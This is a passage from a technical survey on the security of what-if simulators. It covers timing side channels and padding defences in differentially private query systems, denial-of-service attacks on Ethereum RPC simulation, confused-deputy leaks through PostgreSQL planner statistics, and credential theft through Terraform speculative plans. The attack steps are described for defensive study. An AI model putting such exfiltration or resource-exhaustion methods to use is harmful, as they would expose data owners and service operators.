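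Padding makes quick work take as long as slow work, which uses up capacity. On three ordinary queries, Fuzz was between 2.5 and 6.8 times slower than the unprotected system. A server that answers one-second queries one at a time can handle 3,600 an hour. If each query takes 2.5 times as long, it can handle 1,440, and at 6.8 times as long, about 530.

Fuzz spent most of the extra time on waiting and padding. The slowest query repeatedly sorted the records into three groups. A group's size would reveal something about the data, so Fuzz processed each group as if it contained every record, which tripled the work.

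While Fuzz waits, the server can't do other work. One processor core runs the query and a second only tracks the time. If a simulator instead started someone else's scenario while a finished answer waited for its release time, the second scenario's start time would depend on how long the first had really taken, and the second asker might be able to see the difference.

Padding reduces throughput most when a few scenarios take far longer than the rest. Suppose 99 scenarios in every 100 take one second and the other takes 100 seconds. The average is about two seconds, so a server handles roughly 1,800 an hour. If the owner pads them all to 100 seconds, the server handles 36. Stopping scenarios at ten seconds and padding the shorter ones to ten would raise that to 360, but one scenario in 100 would never finish.

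Xu, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2018) put the overhead of padding everything to the worst case at up to several orders of magnitude in *Using Differential Privacy to Efficiently Mitigate Side Channels in Distributed Analytics*. Boenisch and colleagues rejected artificial delays for Diffix because, in their experience, real users found the resulting performance unacceptable. They instead banned some query forms that an attacker could use to cause a delay.

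Padding can also help an attacker who wants to overload the system. In Fuzz, whoever submits the query sets the time limit T, and the system uses all of it for every record. On a database of 10,000 records, a query that does nothing, with a limit of one second, would occupy a server for nearly three hours. The database owner can prevent this by capping T. Refusing a large T reveals nothing about the data, because T is part of the query.

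### Timing differences that Fuzz missed

Fuzz controlled the time of each microquery but not of the step that added up the results, which performs one addition per record. In 2015, *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*, by Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, showed that the time addition takes depends on the numbers, although Fuzz's designers had assumed it was constant.

Computers usually store fractions in floating point, a format with a special form for numbers extremely close to zero, called subnormal numbers. Many processors are slow at arithmetic with them. On one Intel processor, multiplication with a subnormal number took more than 200 clock cycles, compared with 4 for an ordinary multiplication.

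The researchers wrote a microquery that returned 10⁻³¹⁰, a subnormal number, for the target and 0 for everyone else. Once Fuzz had added the target's value, its running total stayed subnormal, which made every later addition slightly slower. The target was in row 31 of a census database of a million people, so almost a million additions were slower. The query averaged 50.489 seconds with the target present and 50.309 seconds without. The researchers ran each case only four times, but the slowest run without the target was still 0.15 seconds faster than the fastest run with it.

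The researchers repaired the fault by replacing floating-point arithmetic with their own version that uses only whole-number instructions. All their test queries then took between 50.717 and 50.771 seconds, and they could not find a working version of the attack. For a query returning only zeros, the repair made Fuzz less than 1% slower than it was originally. But the repair depends on whole-number instructions taking a constant time. The researchers found that division on Intel processors does not, so they had to write their own version of it, and they could not rule out similar problems in future processors.

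The noise added for differential privacy can itself leak information through timing. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, studied programs that draw random noise by simulating repeated coin tosses until one comes up heads. The number of tosses sets the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to produce. An attacker who could infer the size from the timing could narrow the true value to two possibilities, one for positive noise and one for negative. Google's differential privacy library used a different method that also took longer to draw larger noise.

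The researchers tested an attack on the sum of a column of credit amounts, protected by Google's library, to determine whether one person's amount was 0 or 5,000. The attack was right 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and its success rate rose with ε to as much as 99.65% in tests up to ε = 10.

These rates do not show that timing helped. With this kind of noise, an attacker who ignored the timing and chose whichever true total is closer to the noisy answer would be right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), which is 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10. The researchers' measurements of the noise programs alone are better evidence, because the average time rose steadily with the size of the noise over millions of draws. The leak is real, but the experiment does not establish how much an attacker learns from one timing beyond what one noisy answer reveals.

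Producing an answer took 37.1 microseconds on average and 40.3 at most, so padding every answer to 41 microseconds increased the average time by only 10.5%.

### When the attacker runs the computer

All of these attacks work from outside, but an attacker who controls the computer can see much more, even if the data sits inside a confidential virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues used their SNPeek toolkit to measure how much a hostile program inside such a machine could pass to the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine but is not supposed to see its data.

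The program was a custom query for an advertising database. It ran in a language sandbox, with no permission to write logs or send messages. The processor encrypted the program's memory, but the hypervisor could still detect which blocks of it changed. The program set aside 256 blocks, one for each possible value of a byte, and for each secret byte it wrote to the block with that number. The block that changed revealed the byte to the hypervisor.

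This is a covert channel, a side channel that the sending program uses on purpose. It carried 497 kilobits a second, or about 62,000 characters, and the researchers recorded no errors. At that rate, a secret such as the warehouse's stock would take about 20 microseconds to send.

A remote asker could not use this channel, because it needs the cooperation of whoever controls the hypervisor. The channel matters when the data's owner does not trust the company running the simulator, or when a company runs its own copy of the simulator on data it is not supposed to see. Fuzz would not protect the data in either case, because its design assumes a private, secure machine.

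### Releasing answers on a predicted schedule

Delaying every answer to the worst-case response time reveals nothing through timing but wastes a lot of capacity. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a compromise that delays a system's outputs so that their timing leaks no more than a chosen number of bits. A lower limit makes the system slower.

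*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes how the method would work for a query system. The system first predicts how long a query will take. If the query finishes early, the system holds the answer until the predicted time. If it overruns, the system raises its prediction and releases the answer at the new time. The asker learns something from the timing only when a query overruns.

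A simple version shows why this limits the leak. Suppose the first prediction is 1 second, each failure doubles it, and no scenario takes longer than 1,024 seconds. The delay can then have only 11 values (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024) and can never fall. For N scenarios, the number of possible sequences of delays is the binomial coefficient

C(N + 10, 10).

The timing can leak at most log₂ of this number. For 1,000 scenarios that is about 78 bits, and for a million about 178. Without the schedule, an asker who could time answers to the nearest second might get 10 bits from each scenario, or 10,000 bits from 1,000 of them.

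A limit of 78 bits would protect most of a 256-bit encryption key, but not the warehouse's stock count, which is only 10 bits. The competitor can submit scenarios that overrun the current prediction if the stock is at least k and finish at once if it is not. Finding a stock of 677 takes ten scenarios, five of which overrun. Each overrun doubles the prediction, so it rises from 1 second to 32. The competitor learns all 10 bits, and everyone who asks later waits 32 seconds for an answer that used to take one.

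*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extended the method to services with many clients and allowed the prediction to depend on any public information. A simulator could, for example, make separate predictions for long and short types of scenario. It could also keep a separate prediction for each account, so that one asker could not slow down the rest. But an attacker could then open more accounts, each with a new allowance of leaked bits.

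### Random delays

A system can also treat running time as part of the answer and add noise to it. Haeberlen and colleagues considered this for Fuzz but noted that a system can only delay an answer, not send it before it is ready. To get around this, the system can add a standard delay to every answer and vary that delay up or down. Very occasionally, the noise would require sending an answer before it is ready, so the guarantee has to allow a small probability of failure, usually written δ (delta).

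*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) studies how much random delay a program needs to keep its running time from leaking data, partly because fixing the running time limits how much data the program can process. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) requires the output and the running time together to satisfy differential privacy. Protecting them separately might not be enough, because the running time could reveal the noise added to the output.

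Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to the amount of work by adding a random number of dummy rows to a query's intermediate results. In early tests, this was several orders of magnitude more efficient than padding to the worst case. However, the dummy rows use up some of the same privacy budget as the answers, so an owner who wants faster queries must accept either a weaker guarantee or fewer answers.

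The SNPeek study tested dummy entries in a program that finds the most popular web addresses across many people's devices. One loop ran once for each different address, so an unusual address added a step that the hypervisor could detect. Padding the list to include every possible address would have been extremely inefficient, but about 200 dummy entries were enough for a strong privacy guarantee (ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a billion), a modest addition when at least 10,000 people contribute data. The dummies hid the extra step, but an attacker could still detect the unusual address from the program's memory use at an earlier stage.

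## How can cheap questions exhaust a simulator?

A simulator's owner chooses to use some of its capacity on padding and dummy entries. An asker can use up far more without the owner's consent, because a scenario takes almost no effort to submit but may take seconds or hours to run.

Suppose a simulator has eight workers, each running one scenario at a time. Together they can finish 160 scenarios a second if each takes 50 milliseconds, but only 1.6 a second if each takes 5 seconds. An attacker can therefore keep all eight workers busy by sending eight slow scenarios every five seconds, a hundredth of the traffic the simulator can handle when scenarios are quick.

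To overload the eight workers, an attacker only has to exceed the capacity that honest users leave free. The number of workers a stream of scenarios requires is its arrival rate per second multiplied by the seconds each scenario takes. Suppose honest users send 100 quick scenarios a second, which require five workers, and the attacker sends one slow scenario a second, which requires another five. Together they require ten workers, so unfinished work builds up. After a minute, the backlog would take one worker 120 seconds to clear, and a new scenario waits about 15 seconds for one of the eight to become free. The attack has increased traffic by only 1%, so an operator who counts requests would hardly notice it.

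Some attackers can find slow scenarios without writing any code. Many common ways of storing data are fast on typical input but very slow on a few unusual inputs. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, described attacks that deliberately supply these slow inputs. A hash table, for example, files each item under a number computed from its name, so a computer can find it without a long search. If an attacker chooses 10,000 names that all produce the same number, the computer may have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000.

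### Why the cost is unknown until the scenario runs

A simulator's owner can refuse scenarios that need too much computation before running them, provided the amount can be calculated from the request. This is the case if the simulator does a fixed amount of work for each item in a hypothetical order. But if a scenario can contain any program, no method can calculate the amount in advance for every scenario.

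The reason is that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This result is known as the halting problem. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, loops forever if the checker reports that it will finish, and stops if the checker reports that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it can't be right about every program.

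A limit on steps makes the question answerable, because the simulator can run the program until it either finishes or reaches the limit. But this requires the work the owner hoped to avoid, and no shortcut is much faster for every program. The owner could instead ban loops, which would make the number of steps easy to bound in advance but would also rule out many useful scenarios.

### Free simulation on Ethereum

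Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of accounts and programs. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a full copy. The programs are called smart contracts, and every operation in one uses a set amount of gas, Ethereum's unit of computation. Whoever sends a transaction pays for the gas it uses, so an endless loop would stop when the sender's money ran out.

Nodes also offer a full what-if simulator, a function named `eth_call`, which runs a transaction on the node's copy of the current state, returns the result and discards the changes. Many clients, the programs that nodes run, also accept a state override, which lets the caller give an account an imaginary balance or replace a contract's code. Developers use these functions to test contracts and estimate what a transaction will cost. Since Ethereum's state is public, the only concern is resource exhaustion, not leaked secrets.

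A simulated transaction never enters the blockchain, so Ethereum does not charge for it. The node can still count the gas, but its operator decides whether to charge for it. Most applications don't run their own node. They send requests to a company that runs many, called an RPC (remote procedure call) service. These companies usually offered simulations for free to attract developers.

*As Strong As Its Weakest Link*, a 2021 paper by Li, Chen and colleagues, shows how to turn this free service into an attack called DoERS. The attacker places a wasteful contract on the blockchain, then runs one of its functions through `eth_call`, with a number that sets how much work it does. The paper's example contract has three functions: one repeats a calculation, one keeps writing to storage and one reserves a huge amount of memory. Placing the contract costs a small fee, but an attacker can avoid the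 fee by sending the code in a state override. This also gets around an operator's ban on known hostile contracts, because the code never needs an address on the blockchain.

### Tests on nine services

In April 2020, the researchers tested nine leading RPC services, which they did not name. To look for a cap on each simulation, they used the same halving search as the warehouse competitor, changing the size of a request and watching for an "out of gas" error. Five services had no cap. The other four capped each simulation at 1.5 to 50 times the gas allowed for a full block of real transactions.

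To measure the damage, one rented computer sent an ordinary request every two seconds and timed the reply, while another sent the attack. The researchers started with small attacks and increased them only until the effect was clear. Tang, Li and colleagues, in *Ethical Challenges in Blockchain Network Measurement Research*, explain that they limited the length and computation of each test to avoid harming real businesses. The table gives the attack settings and the slowdown of ordinary requests, with gas measured in full blocks:

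| Service | Cap on one simulation | Gas per attack call | Attack calls | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 13 | 10 a second | 16× |
| 2 | none | 0.2 | 30 a second | 3.8× |
| 3 | 50 | 19.5 | one in total | 30× |
| 4 | none | 0.3 | 30 a second | 4× |
| 5 | none | 5,000 | one in total | 10× |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 200 a second | 5× |
| 7 | none | 32.5 | 10 a second | 15× |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 200 a second | 110× |
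| 9 | 5 | 0.3 | 30 a second | 2.1× |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 2.1 to 50 times, which leaves out Service 8. The attacks differed in size and stopped early, so the table cannot rank the services or show how bad a real attack would be. It does show that capping each simulation was not enough. Service 8 had the tightest cap but the largest slowdown, because the researchers sent it 200 calls a second, each within the cap.

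A single call could overload a service that had no cap. A larger test on Service 5 raised the response time from 0.2 seconds to 30 seconds. Ethereum clients had a five-second timeout, but it took effect only between instructions, so it couldn't stop the attack from reserving all its memory in a single instruction.

The researchers could test more aggressively on their own 32-core server. When it received 150 calls a second, each using 65% of a block's gas, it failed to process 91% of new blocks over ten minutes. A node that far behind simulates on old data, so the answers it does return may be wrong. The researchers' demonstration page, *Denial of Ethereum RPC Services (DoERS) Attacks*, describes another test on a local machine, in which an attack of 300 calls a second increased the time to look up an account balance from 31 to 967 milliseconds.

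### Work that nobody pays for

Charging for computation doesn't fully solve this problem on Ethereum, because senders pay for a real transaction only if it enters a block. Before that, block builders have to simulate candidates from a pool of waiting transactions to find out which are valid and worth including.

*Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum* (Yaish, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that leaves that work unpaid. Some builders and validators (the participants who add blocks to the chain) refuse any transaction that deals with an address under US sanctions. The attacker's contract checks which validator the block is for and, if that validator enforces sanctions, uses up a full block's worth of gas before sending a payment to a sanctioned address. The victim discovers the payment only at the end, has to discard the transaction and collects no fee. For any other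 validator, the contract runs a short branch that uses only 12.5% more gas than the cheapest possible transaction. Because of the halting problem, the victim cannot reliably screen for the forbidden payment without running the code.

Creating one of these transactions took 55 microseconds, and checking it took about 0.1 seconds, nearly 2,000 times as long. Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, which leaves time for about 120 checks. On a private test network, 140 attack transactions left the victim building empty blocks throughout the 100-block test.

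The attack is cheap because the attacker pays only when someone who doesn't enforce sanctions includes the transaction. The researchers put the cost of placing the contract at $27.13 and the fee for each included transaction at $5.30. They assumed that 53% of blocks came from participants who enforced sanctions, so the attacker would expect to pay in the other 47% of cases:

27.13 + 140 × 5.30 × 0.47 ≈ $376.

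If nobody enforced sanctions, the same transactions would cost about $770 and would no longer waste anyone's time. These figures use prices from late 2022 and early 2023. At those prices, an ordinary transaction that used a full block's gas would cost $6,741.

Faster hardware helped less than might be expected. It took 80 attack transactions to stop a computer using 8 threads from including honest ones, and 140 to stop a different computer using 128 threads. Transactions in a block often depend on one another, so a builder cannot simply run them all at once. Yaish and colleagues also describe an attack that pushes honest transactions out of the waiting pool, using chains of transactions that become invalid once the first one runs. An attacker can combine it with the first attack.

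One proposed repair is to let senders list every address a transaction will touch. A builder could then check the list before doing any work. If the transaction touched an address not on the list, it would stop and the sender would pay for the gas used so far. But some legitimate transactions touch different addresses depending on the state when they run, so their senders might have to pay for failed transactions.

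Builders can also simulate in several rounds, trying different orders and dropping transactions that fail. According to Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position Paper*, this weakens the earlier attacks because the slow code runs in an early round, where it delays only the attacker's own threads. In the workaround they propose, an attacker facing n rounds hides the slow code behind n − 1 conditions that depend on the shared state, and sends other transactions to set up those conditions. The slow code then runs only in the last round, when the builder executes all the transactions in sequence. The paper reports no measurements, so the attack's potential damage is unknown. However, its argument applies to any fixed number of rounds, and it shows why a trial run cannot guarantee how much computation a scenario will need once the state has changed.

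### A cap set to zero

A resource cap works only if the operator turns it on. After Li and colleagues reported their attack in May 2020, the developers of Geth, a widely used Ethereum client, set a new default limit of 25 million gas per simulation, but not every other client did the same.

Zhong, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Is My RPC Response Reliable?*, built a tool that sends the same requests to five Ethereum clients and looks for disagreements. In versions from February 2025, they found that Besu, which ran on about 16% of nodes, had a default gas cap of zero, meaning no cap. Besu accepted any gas limit a caller supplied, so a contract with an endless loop was enough to tie up a node. Besu's developers later fixed the fault and listed the fix as a breaking change, one that can stop existing programs from working.

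The tool detected 20 faults, five of which could exhaust a node's processor or memory. One was in `eth_estimateGas`, which simulates a transaction to estimate how much gas it needs. In one client, it also accepted an unlimited amount of gas. Three others involved searches of old records, so a node can run out of resources without simulating anything. Comparing the five clients will not reveal a weakness they all share, so the count is a minimum. Operators need to check the limits of the exact client and version they use, because clients that follow the same specification can have very different defaults.

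### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | How an attacker gets around it | Honest users it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | One endless or enormous scenario | Many scenarios just under the limit, or steps that take unusually long | Analysts with large scenarios |
| Timeout | One slow scenario, whatever its number of steps | Many scenarios just under the limit, or one step that the timeout can't interrupt | Anyone whose scenario runs slowly because the server is busy |
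| Quota per account | A flood from one account | Many accounts | People who share an account or internet address |
| Charging | Attacks that cost more than they gain | Underpriced steps, or work that escapes the bill | Users with little money |
| Separate queues | Slow scenarios that delay quick ones | A flood of quick scenarios | People with slow scenarios |

A step limit can count gas, loop iterations or, in a language world model, tokens. Li and colleagues call a gas limit "necessary but not sufficient". They also describe commercial pressure against a tight limit, citing a service that raised its cap from 2 blocks of gas to 10 for the sake of its customers. If one kind of step takes far longer than its count reflects, an attacker can exhaust the simulator within the limit by filling a scenario with that step.

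**Timeouts.** A timeout limits running time directly, but timeouts are usually long. A five-second timeout would allow every slow scenario in the example at the start of this section, and 1.6 of them a second would still fill the eight workers. To keep ten a second from filling the workers, the owner would have to stop each one in less than 0.8 seconds. A timeout also becomes stricter for honest askers during an attack, because a scenario that normally takes one second would fail if the server slowed down tenfold. A step limit would affect it the same way at any time. A timeout can also reveal real state if the asker can see that it occurred.

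Most quotas limit the number of requests, which does little against slow scenarios. One of the nine services advertised a limit of five requests a second for each internet address. If each request took five seconds, a single address could occupy 25 workers. It is better to limit the worker time each account can use. If the limit were half a second of one worker's time every second, an honest user could still run ten quick scenarios a second. An attacker could run only one five-second scenario every ten seconds and would need 16 accounts to fill the eight workers.

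Li and colleagues recommend limiting the total gas that each client uses, but they point out that anyone can open more accounts or use more addresses. Requiring proof of identity would make that harder, but it would also shut out people who just visit a web page that uses the service. Li and colleagues instead suggest identifying hostile clients by their unusual use of resources, which works only if honest clients rarely use resources in the same way.

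An application identifies itself to an RPC service with an API key, a code that its web page has to reveal to every visitor. An attacker can copy the key and use up the application's shared quota, which locks out its real users while the service keeps running normally for everyone else.

Charging for queries may not deter an attack, even if the price covers the cost of computing. Occupying eight workers for an hour uses 28,800 seconds of worker time. At a hundredth of a cent per second, the bill is $2.88, which is very little for a bidder who can win an auction by delaying rival bids. A price can also fail to cover the cost of computing. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the attacks of 2016, when someone flooded Ethereum with operations priced far below the work they caused, and developers had to make emergency changes.

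People will also pay for computation that leaves the state unchanged. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) counted nearly 1.4 billion such transactions, which made up 2.6% of transactions on Ethereum, but 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base, two networks built on top of Ethereum. Most of those on Optimism and Base came from speculative attempts to make trading profits, which lost money on average after fees.

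Li and colleagues propose a refundable deposit, which the service would keep if it detected an attack. Honest users would get their deposit back unless the service mistook a large but legitimate analysis for an attack.

**Separate queues.** The simulator can't identify slow scenarios in advance, but it can start every scenario in a fast queue and move any that run too long to a slow queue. Suppose six of the eight workers handle the fast queue, the other two handle the slow queue, and scenarios move after 0.1 seconds. The attacker's 1.6 slow scenarios a second then take up less than a fifth of one fast worker's time, so the six can still finish about 117 quick scenarios a second. However, an honest asker with a slow scenario has to wait in the slow queue, which keeps getting longer. The attacker can also still fill the fast queue by sending 60 scenarios a second that each take just under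 0.1 seconds.

Some RPC services already separated their customers by sending each one's requests to particular computers. Service 5 did this by IP address. An attack slowed the researchers' ordinary requests tenfold when it came from the same address, but had no visible effect when it came from a different one. Service 4 sorted requests by API key, so an attacker with an application's public key could reach the same computers as the application's real users.

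Li and colleagues favor sending each simulation to a randomly chosen computer and keeping real transactions on a separate system that preserves their order. Service 6 had at least 192 computers but sent all the requests that arrived within a minute to no more than three of them. An attack of 200 calls a second would put about 67 calls a second on each of those three, but only about one on each computer if the calls were spread randomly across 192. Random assignment would stop the attacker from singling out one customer, but every customer would share the remaining slowdown.

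If a simulator holds secrets, moving slow scenarios to another queue adds a timing side channel, because the extra wait can show that a scenario ran too long. The owner could instead have users choose a queue when they submit a scenario, but the simulator would still have to hide any timeout.

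## Whose permissions should decide what a scenario may read?

Resource caps and queues limit how much of a simulator someone can use, but not which facts a scenario may read. The warehouse owner's simulator has permission to see the exact stock, but the competitor does not. If the simulator uses its own permission to answer anyone who asks, the competitor effectively gets that permission too.

Programmers call this fault the confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging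 output. The customer had no permission to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had permissions from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify whose permissions a request relied on. Hardy rejects the obvious fix, checking the file name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people might have a good reason to write there. He instead recommends capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because they didn't have one.

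At Tymshare, an outsider's input reached a protected file. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns the influence of untrusted input on trusted data. A simulator needs the equivalent rule for confidentiality, because the problem there is protected data reaching an outsider.

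### The permission rule

The rule is that an asker should learn nothing from a scenario that they could not read directly. Let V(S) be the part of the real state S that a particular asker may read, and let f(S, q) include everything the asker can observe, such as errors and running time. Then for every scenario q and every two states S and S′,

if V(S) = V(S′), then f(S, q) = f(S′, q).

This is noninterference for the facts hidden from that asker. The answer may still depend on any fact the asker is allowed to see, so the same scenario can leak when the competitor submits it but be harmless when the warehouse manager does.

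### Estimates from data a user cannot read

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, shows how hard the rule is to enforce. Before it runs a query, its planner estimates how many rows each condition will match and uses the estimates to choose the fastest method, though this is not a full simulation. PostgreSQL bases the estimates on statistics it collects by sampling each column, including the most common values. Ordinary users cannot read these statistics directly.

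PostgreSQL's query planner reads column statistics on every user's behalf. *Planner Statistics and Security* explains that when a query looks for a particular value, the planner compares it with the stored common values, using the query's comparison operator. Users can define their own operators, so an attacker could write one that records every value it receives and use it in a query on a salary table. The planner would then pass real salaries to the operator.

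This flaw is CVE-2017-7484 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The planner ran the operator before PostgreSQL had checked whether the user could read the table, so even a refused query could leak data. Eisentraut and Lane, in *Add security checks to selectivity estimation functions*, describe a repair that lets the planner use the statistics only if the user has permission to read the table or column, or if the function behind the operator is "leakproof". Otherwise the planner proceeds as if it had no statistics.

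A leakproof function has no side effects and reveals nothing about its inputs except through its result. It can safely compare secret salaries because the result goes to the planner, not the user. A function that fails on some values does not qualify, because its errors can reveal information about those values. Many type-conversion functions even print the offending value in the error message. PostgreSQL does not check whether a function marked leakproof actually is. A proposed text for its manual, PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION .. LEAKPROOF docs*, states that the system assumes such functions are trustworthy and that only a superuser, an administrator with full access, can mark one as leakproof.

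The 2017 repair missed a case that became CVE-2019-10130. PostgreSQL lets an owner hide individual rows, so a manager might have permission to read the salary column but see only the rows for their own team. This manager would pass the 2017 check, which tested whether the user could read the column, but the statistics came from everyone's rows. Rasheed's *Fix security checks for selectivity estimation functions* changed the rule so that if a policy hides any rows, the operator must be leakproof even if the user can read the column.

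PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) reports that users could still get sampled data through views (stored queries that act like tables) and through tables split into several parts. The project rated this flaw 3.1 out of 10 and the 2017 one 4.3, so neither was an emergency, but the developers needed more than eight years and three repairs to apply one rule to one kind of estimate, because each repair missed another path from hidden rows to the statistics. A what-if simulator that combines many sources of data would probably have more such paths.

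The query plan can also reveal hidden rows. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN ANALYZE command runs a query and reports what each step did. In *Restrict EXPLAIN (ANALYZE) for RLS and security_barrier views*, a developer proposes limiting the command because it can print "rows removed by filter: 1". Suppose the manager asks for salaries between 90,000 and 100,000, and the database uses an index to find them. If the manager sees no rows but the report shows one removed, somebody on another team earns a salary in that range, and the manager can find the amount by repeatedly halving the range. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* warns about query plans and running times, and advises owners who worry about such channels not to give any access to the data.

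### A proposal that can run code

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers, databases and networks from text files that describe what should exist. Its record of what it has built, called the state, can contain database passwords. Before changing anything, Terraform compares the files with the state and produces a plan, which lists what it would create, alter or delete. Users can inspect a speculative plan but not carry it out. Speculative planning is close to what-if simulation, although it does not predict how the altered system would behave.

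Teams usually keep these files in a shared repository. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and colleagues review it before accepting it. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can run a speculative plan for each pull request to help the reviewers.

The difficulty is that the files can contain instructions to run a program during planning. trackr.live's *Plan Before Review* (2026) gives the example of an "external" data block, and Ward (2024), in *GitFlops*, adds malicious provider plugins, the components that connect Terraform to cloud services. An attack needs four steps:

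1. The contributor opens a pull request that adds an external data block.
2. The service starts a speculative plan, with access to the real credentials and state.
3. The contributor's program reads them and sends them to another computer.
4. A reviewer looks at the pull request, too late to stop the theft.

HashiCorp's *Security model* states that planning has the same access as making real changes, and it treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write. Each run has its own temporary virtual machine, which separates it from other runs but puts a hostile program on the same machine as the secrets. An attacker who steals credentials may also be able to change the real infrastructure, so this sandbox does not reliably protect integrity either.

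Hiding the plan from the contributor doesn't help, because the hostile program can send the data out itself. According to HashiCorp's *The UI- and VCS-driven Run Workflow*, only people with permission to read a workspace's runs can open the full plan. Marking a variable as "sensitive" hides its value on the screen, but the program can still read it. HashiCorp also removes secrets from logs where it can, but warns customers not to rely on this for security.

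The documented restrictions mostly concern who can start a plan. HCP Terraform does not run speculative plans for pull requests from forks, which are copies of a repository that outsiders can make. Administrators of Terraform Enterprise, the version that customers run themselves, can allow these plans. A stranger therefore cannot start a plan on HCP Terraform by opening a pull request from a fork, but a contractor who can add a branch to the repository can start one, even without a Terraform account. HashiCorp places malicious contributions outside its threat model. It tells customers to restrict access to the repository, turn off speculative plans if they let untrusted people open pull requests, and use temporary credentials. Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use them but do not protect passwords stored in the state.

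G-Research's *Securing Terraform for high integrity workloads* describes a firm that found pull requests could make Terraform Enterprise output secrets. The firm replaced the automatic connection to GitHub with one that waits for a colleague's approval before running a plan. The colleague therefore has to review the change without seeing the plan, which was meant to help with that review.

### Four ways to apply the rule

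Suppose the real stock is 677 and yesterday's was 640. A customer who may not read either number asks whether an order of 650 would ship. The correct answer is yes, but none of these designs gives it:

| Design | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Run the scenario with the customer's permissions | A refusal, because the scenario cannot read the stock |
| Label each output with the data behind it | A refusal, although the simulator has calculated the answer |
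| Replace the stock with a synthetic value of 500 | "No", which is wrong |
| Use yesterday's snapshot | "No", which is wrong |

Running the scenario with the asker's permissions is the simplest design to reason about, because the scenario never reads facts the asker isn't allowed to see and so cannot leak them. PostgreSQL offers this for views, which normally read their tables with the owner's permissions, but which the owner can set to use the caller's instead. The drawback is missing data, which is worse if the simulator doesn't warn the user about it. A salesperson who can see the stock but only their own customers' reservations might conclude that all 677 items are free when colleagues have promised 300 of them. Permissions must also be up to date. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* describes saved query plans that kept applying old row policies after an administrator had changed a user's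 role.

Labels allow the simulator to use hidden facts internally. Each stored value has a label listing who may read it, and each calculated value inherits the labels of all its inputs, including the conditions that determined which steps ran. The simulator releases a result only to someone listed on all of its labels. If a scenario calculates both whether an order would ship and what delivery would cost, the customer can see the delivery cost as long as it depends only on public distances.

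Labels often restrict answers that reveal nothing secret. An order of 0 items ships whatever the stock is, but the answer still carries the stock's label because the program compared the order with the stock. Refusals can also leak information, as they did in Airavat, if a scenario reads the stock only when some other secret is true. The simulator can avoid this by working out the labels before it reads any data and counting every step that might run, but it will then refuse even more answers.

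**Synthetic values.** PostgreSQL uses stand-in values when it plans a query without statistics. The query may run more slowly, but its result is still correct because the estimates affect only how the query is run. In a what-if simulator, a stand-in can change the answer. The owner must also choose it without looking at the real value, since a "typical" stock of 670 would reveal a lot about a stock of 677. Substitution works best for values such as passwords, if the simulation depends only on whether one exists. The substitution has to happen before the scenario runs. HashiCorp shows users a sanitized version of the state for one type of deployment, called a Stack, but plans still read the original.

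An old snapshot protects only facts that change. Suppose the stock can change by at most 40 items a day. A customer who extracts yesterday's stock of 640 knows that today's is between 600 and 680, which is 81 possible values instead of 1,024. By the measure used for the halving search, that leaks about 3.7 bits if all 81 are equally likely. If the 640 came from a week-old snapshot instead, the range would be 360 to 920 and the leak only 0.9 bits. But the changes that hide the current stock also make the answers less reliable. Yesterday's snapshot can give a wrong answer only for orders of 601 to 680 items, while the week-old one can give a wrong answer for any order from 361 to 920.

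### Exact data with a delayed exit

Another design lets the scenario use current secrets but restricts what can leave the sandbox and when. Flashbots, an organization that develops software for Ethereum, has built such a system for traders. The traders' programs simulate trades on the state that would exist after a block, looking for arbitrage, such as buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. Block builders know that state in advance, but it depends on private transactions. A trader who saw a large purchase among them could buy first and push up the price, which is known as front-running.

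*Searching in TDX*, by Bakhtin, Erdmann and colleagues, describes the first version, from September 2024. The trader's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, which keeps its code private. A firewall lets the program send its proposed trades only to the builder. The builder supplies the values that the pending block would change, such as exchange prices, and should leave out entries for known traders and builders. The program therefore receives the final prices but not who traded, in what order or for what fee.

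Traders also need logs to find faults in their programs. A hostile program could copy everything it receives into its log, so Flashbots holds each log back for two minutes, or about ten blocks. The design accepts that the trader will learn the data, but by then the transactions should be in a block and too late to front-run.

The simulation loses little accuracy because it uses exact, current prices. One trader moved its whole program into the system without changing the code. Bakhtin and colleagues report that builders included the trader's trades about as often as before, 440 times in all. This figure comes from the system's developers, covers only one trader, and measures usefulness rather than leakage.

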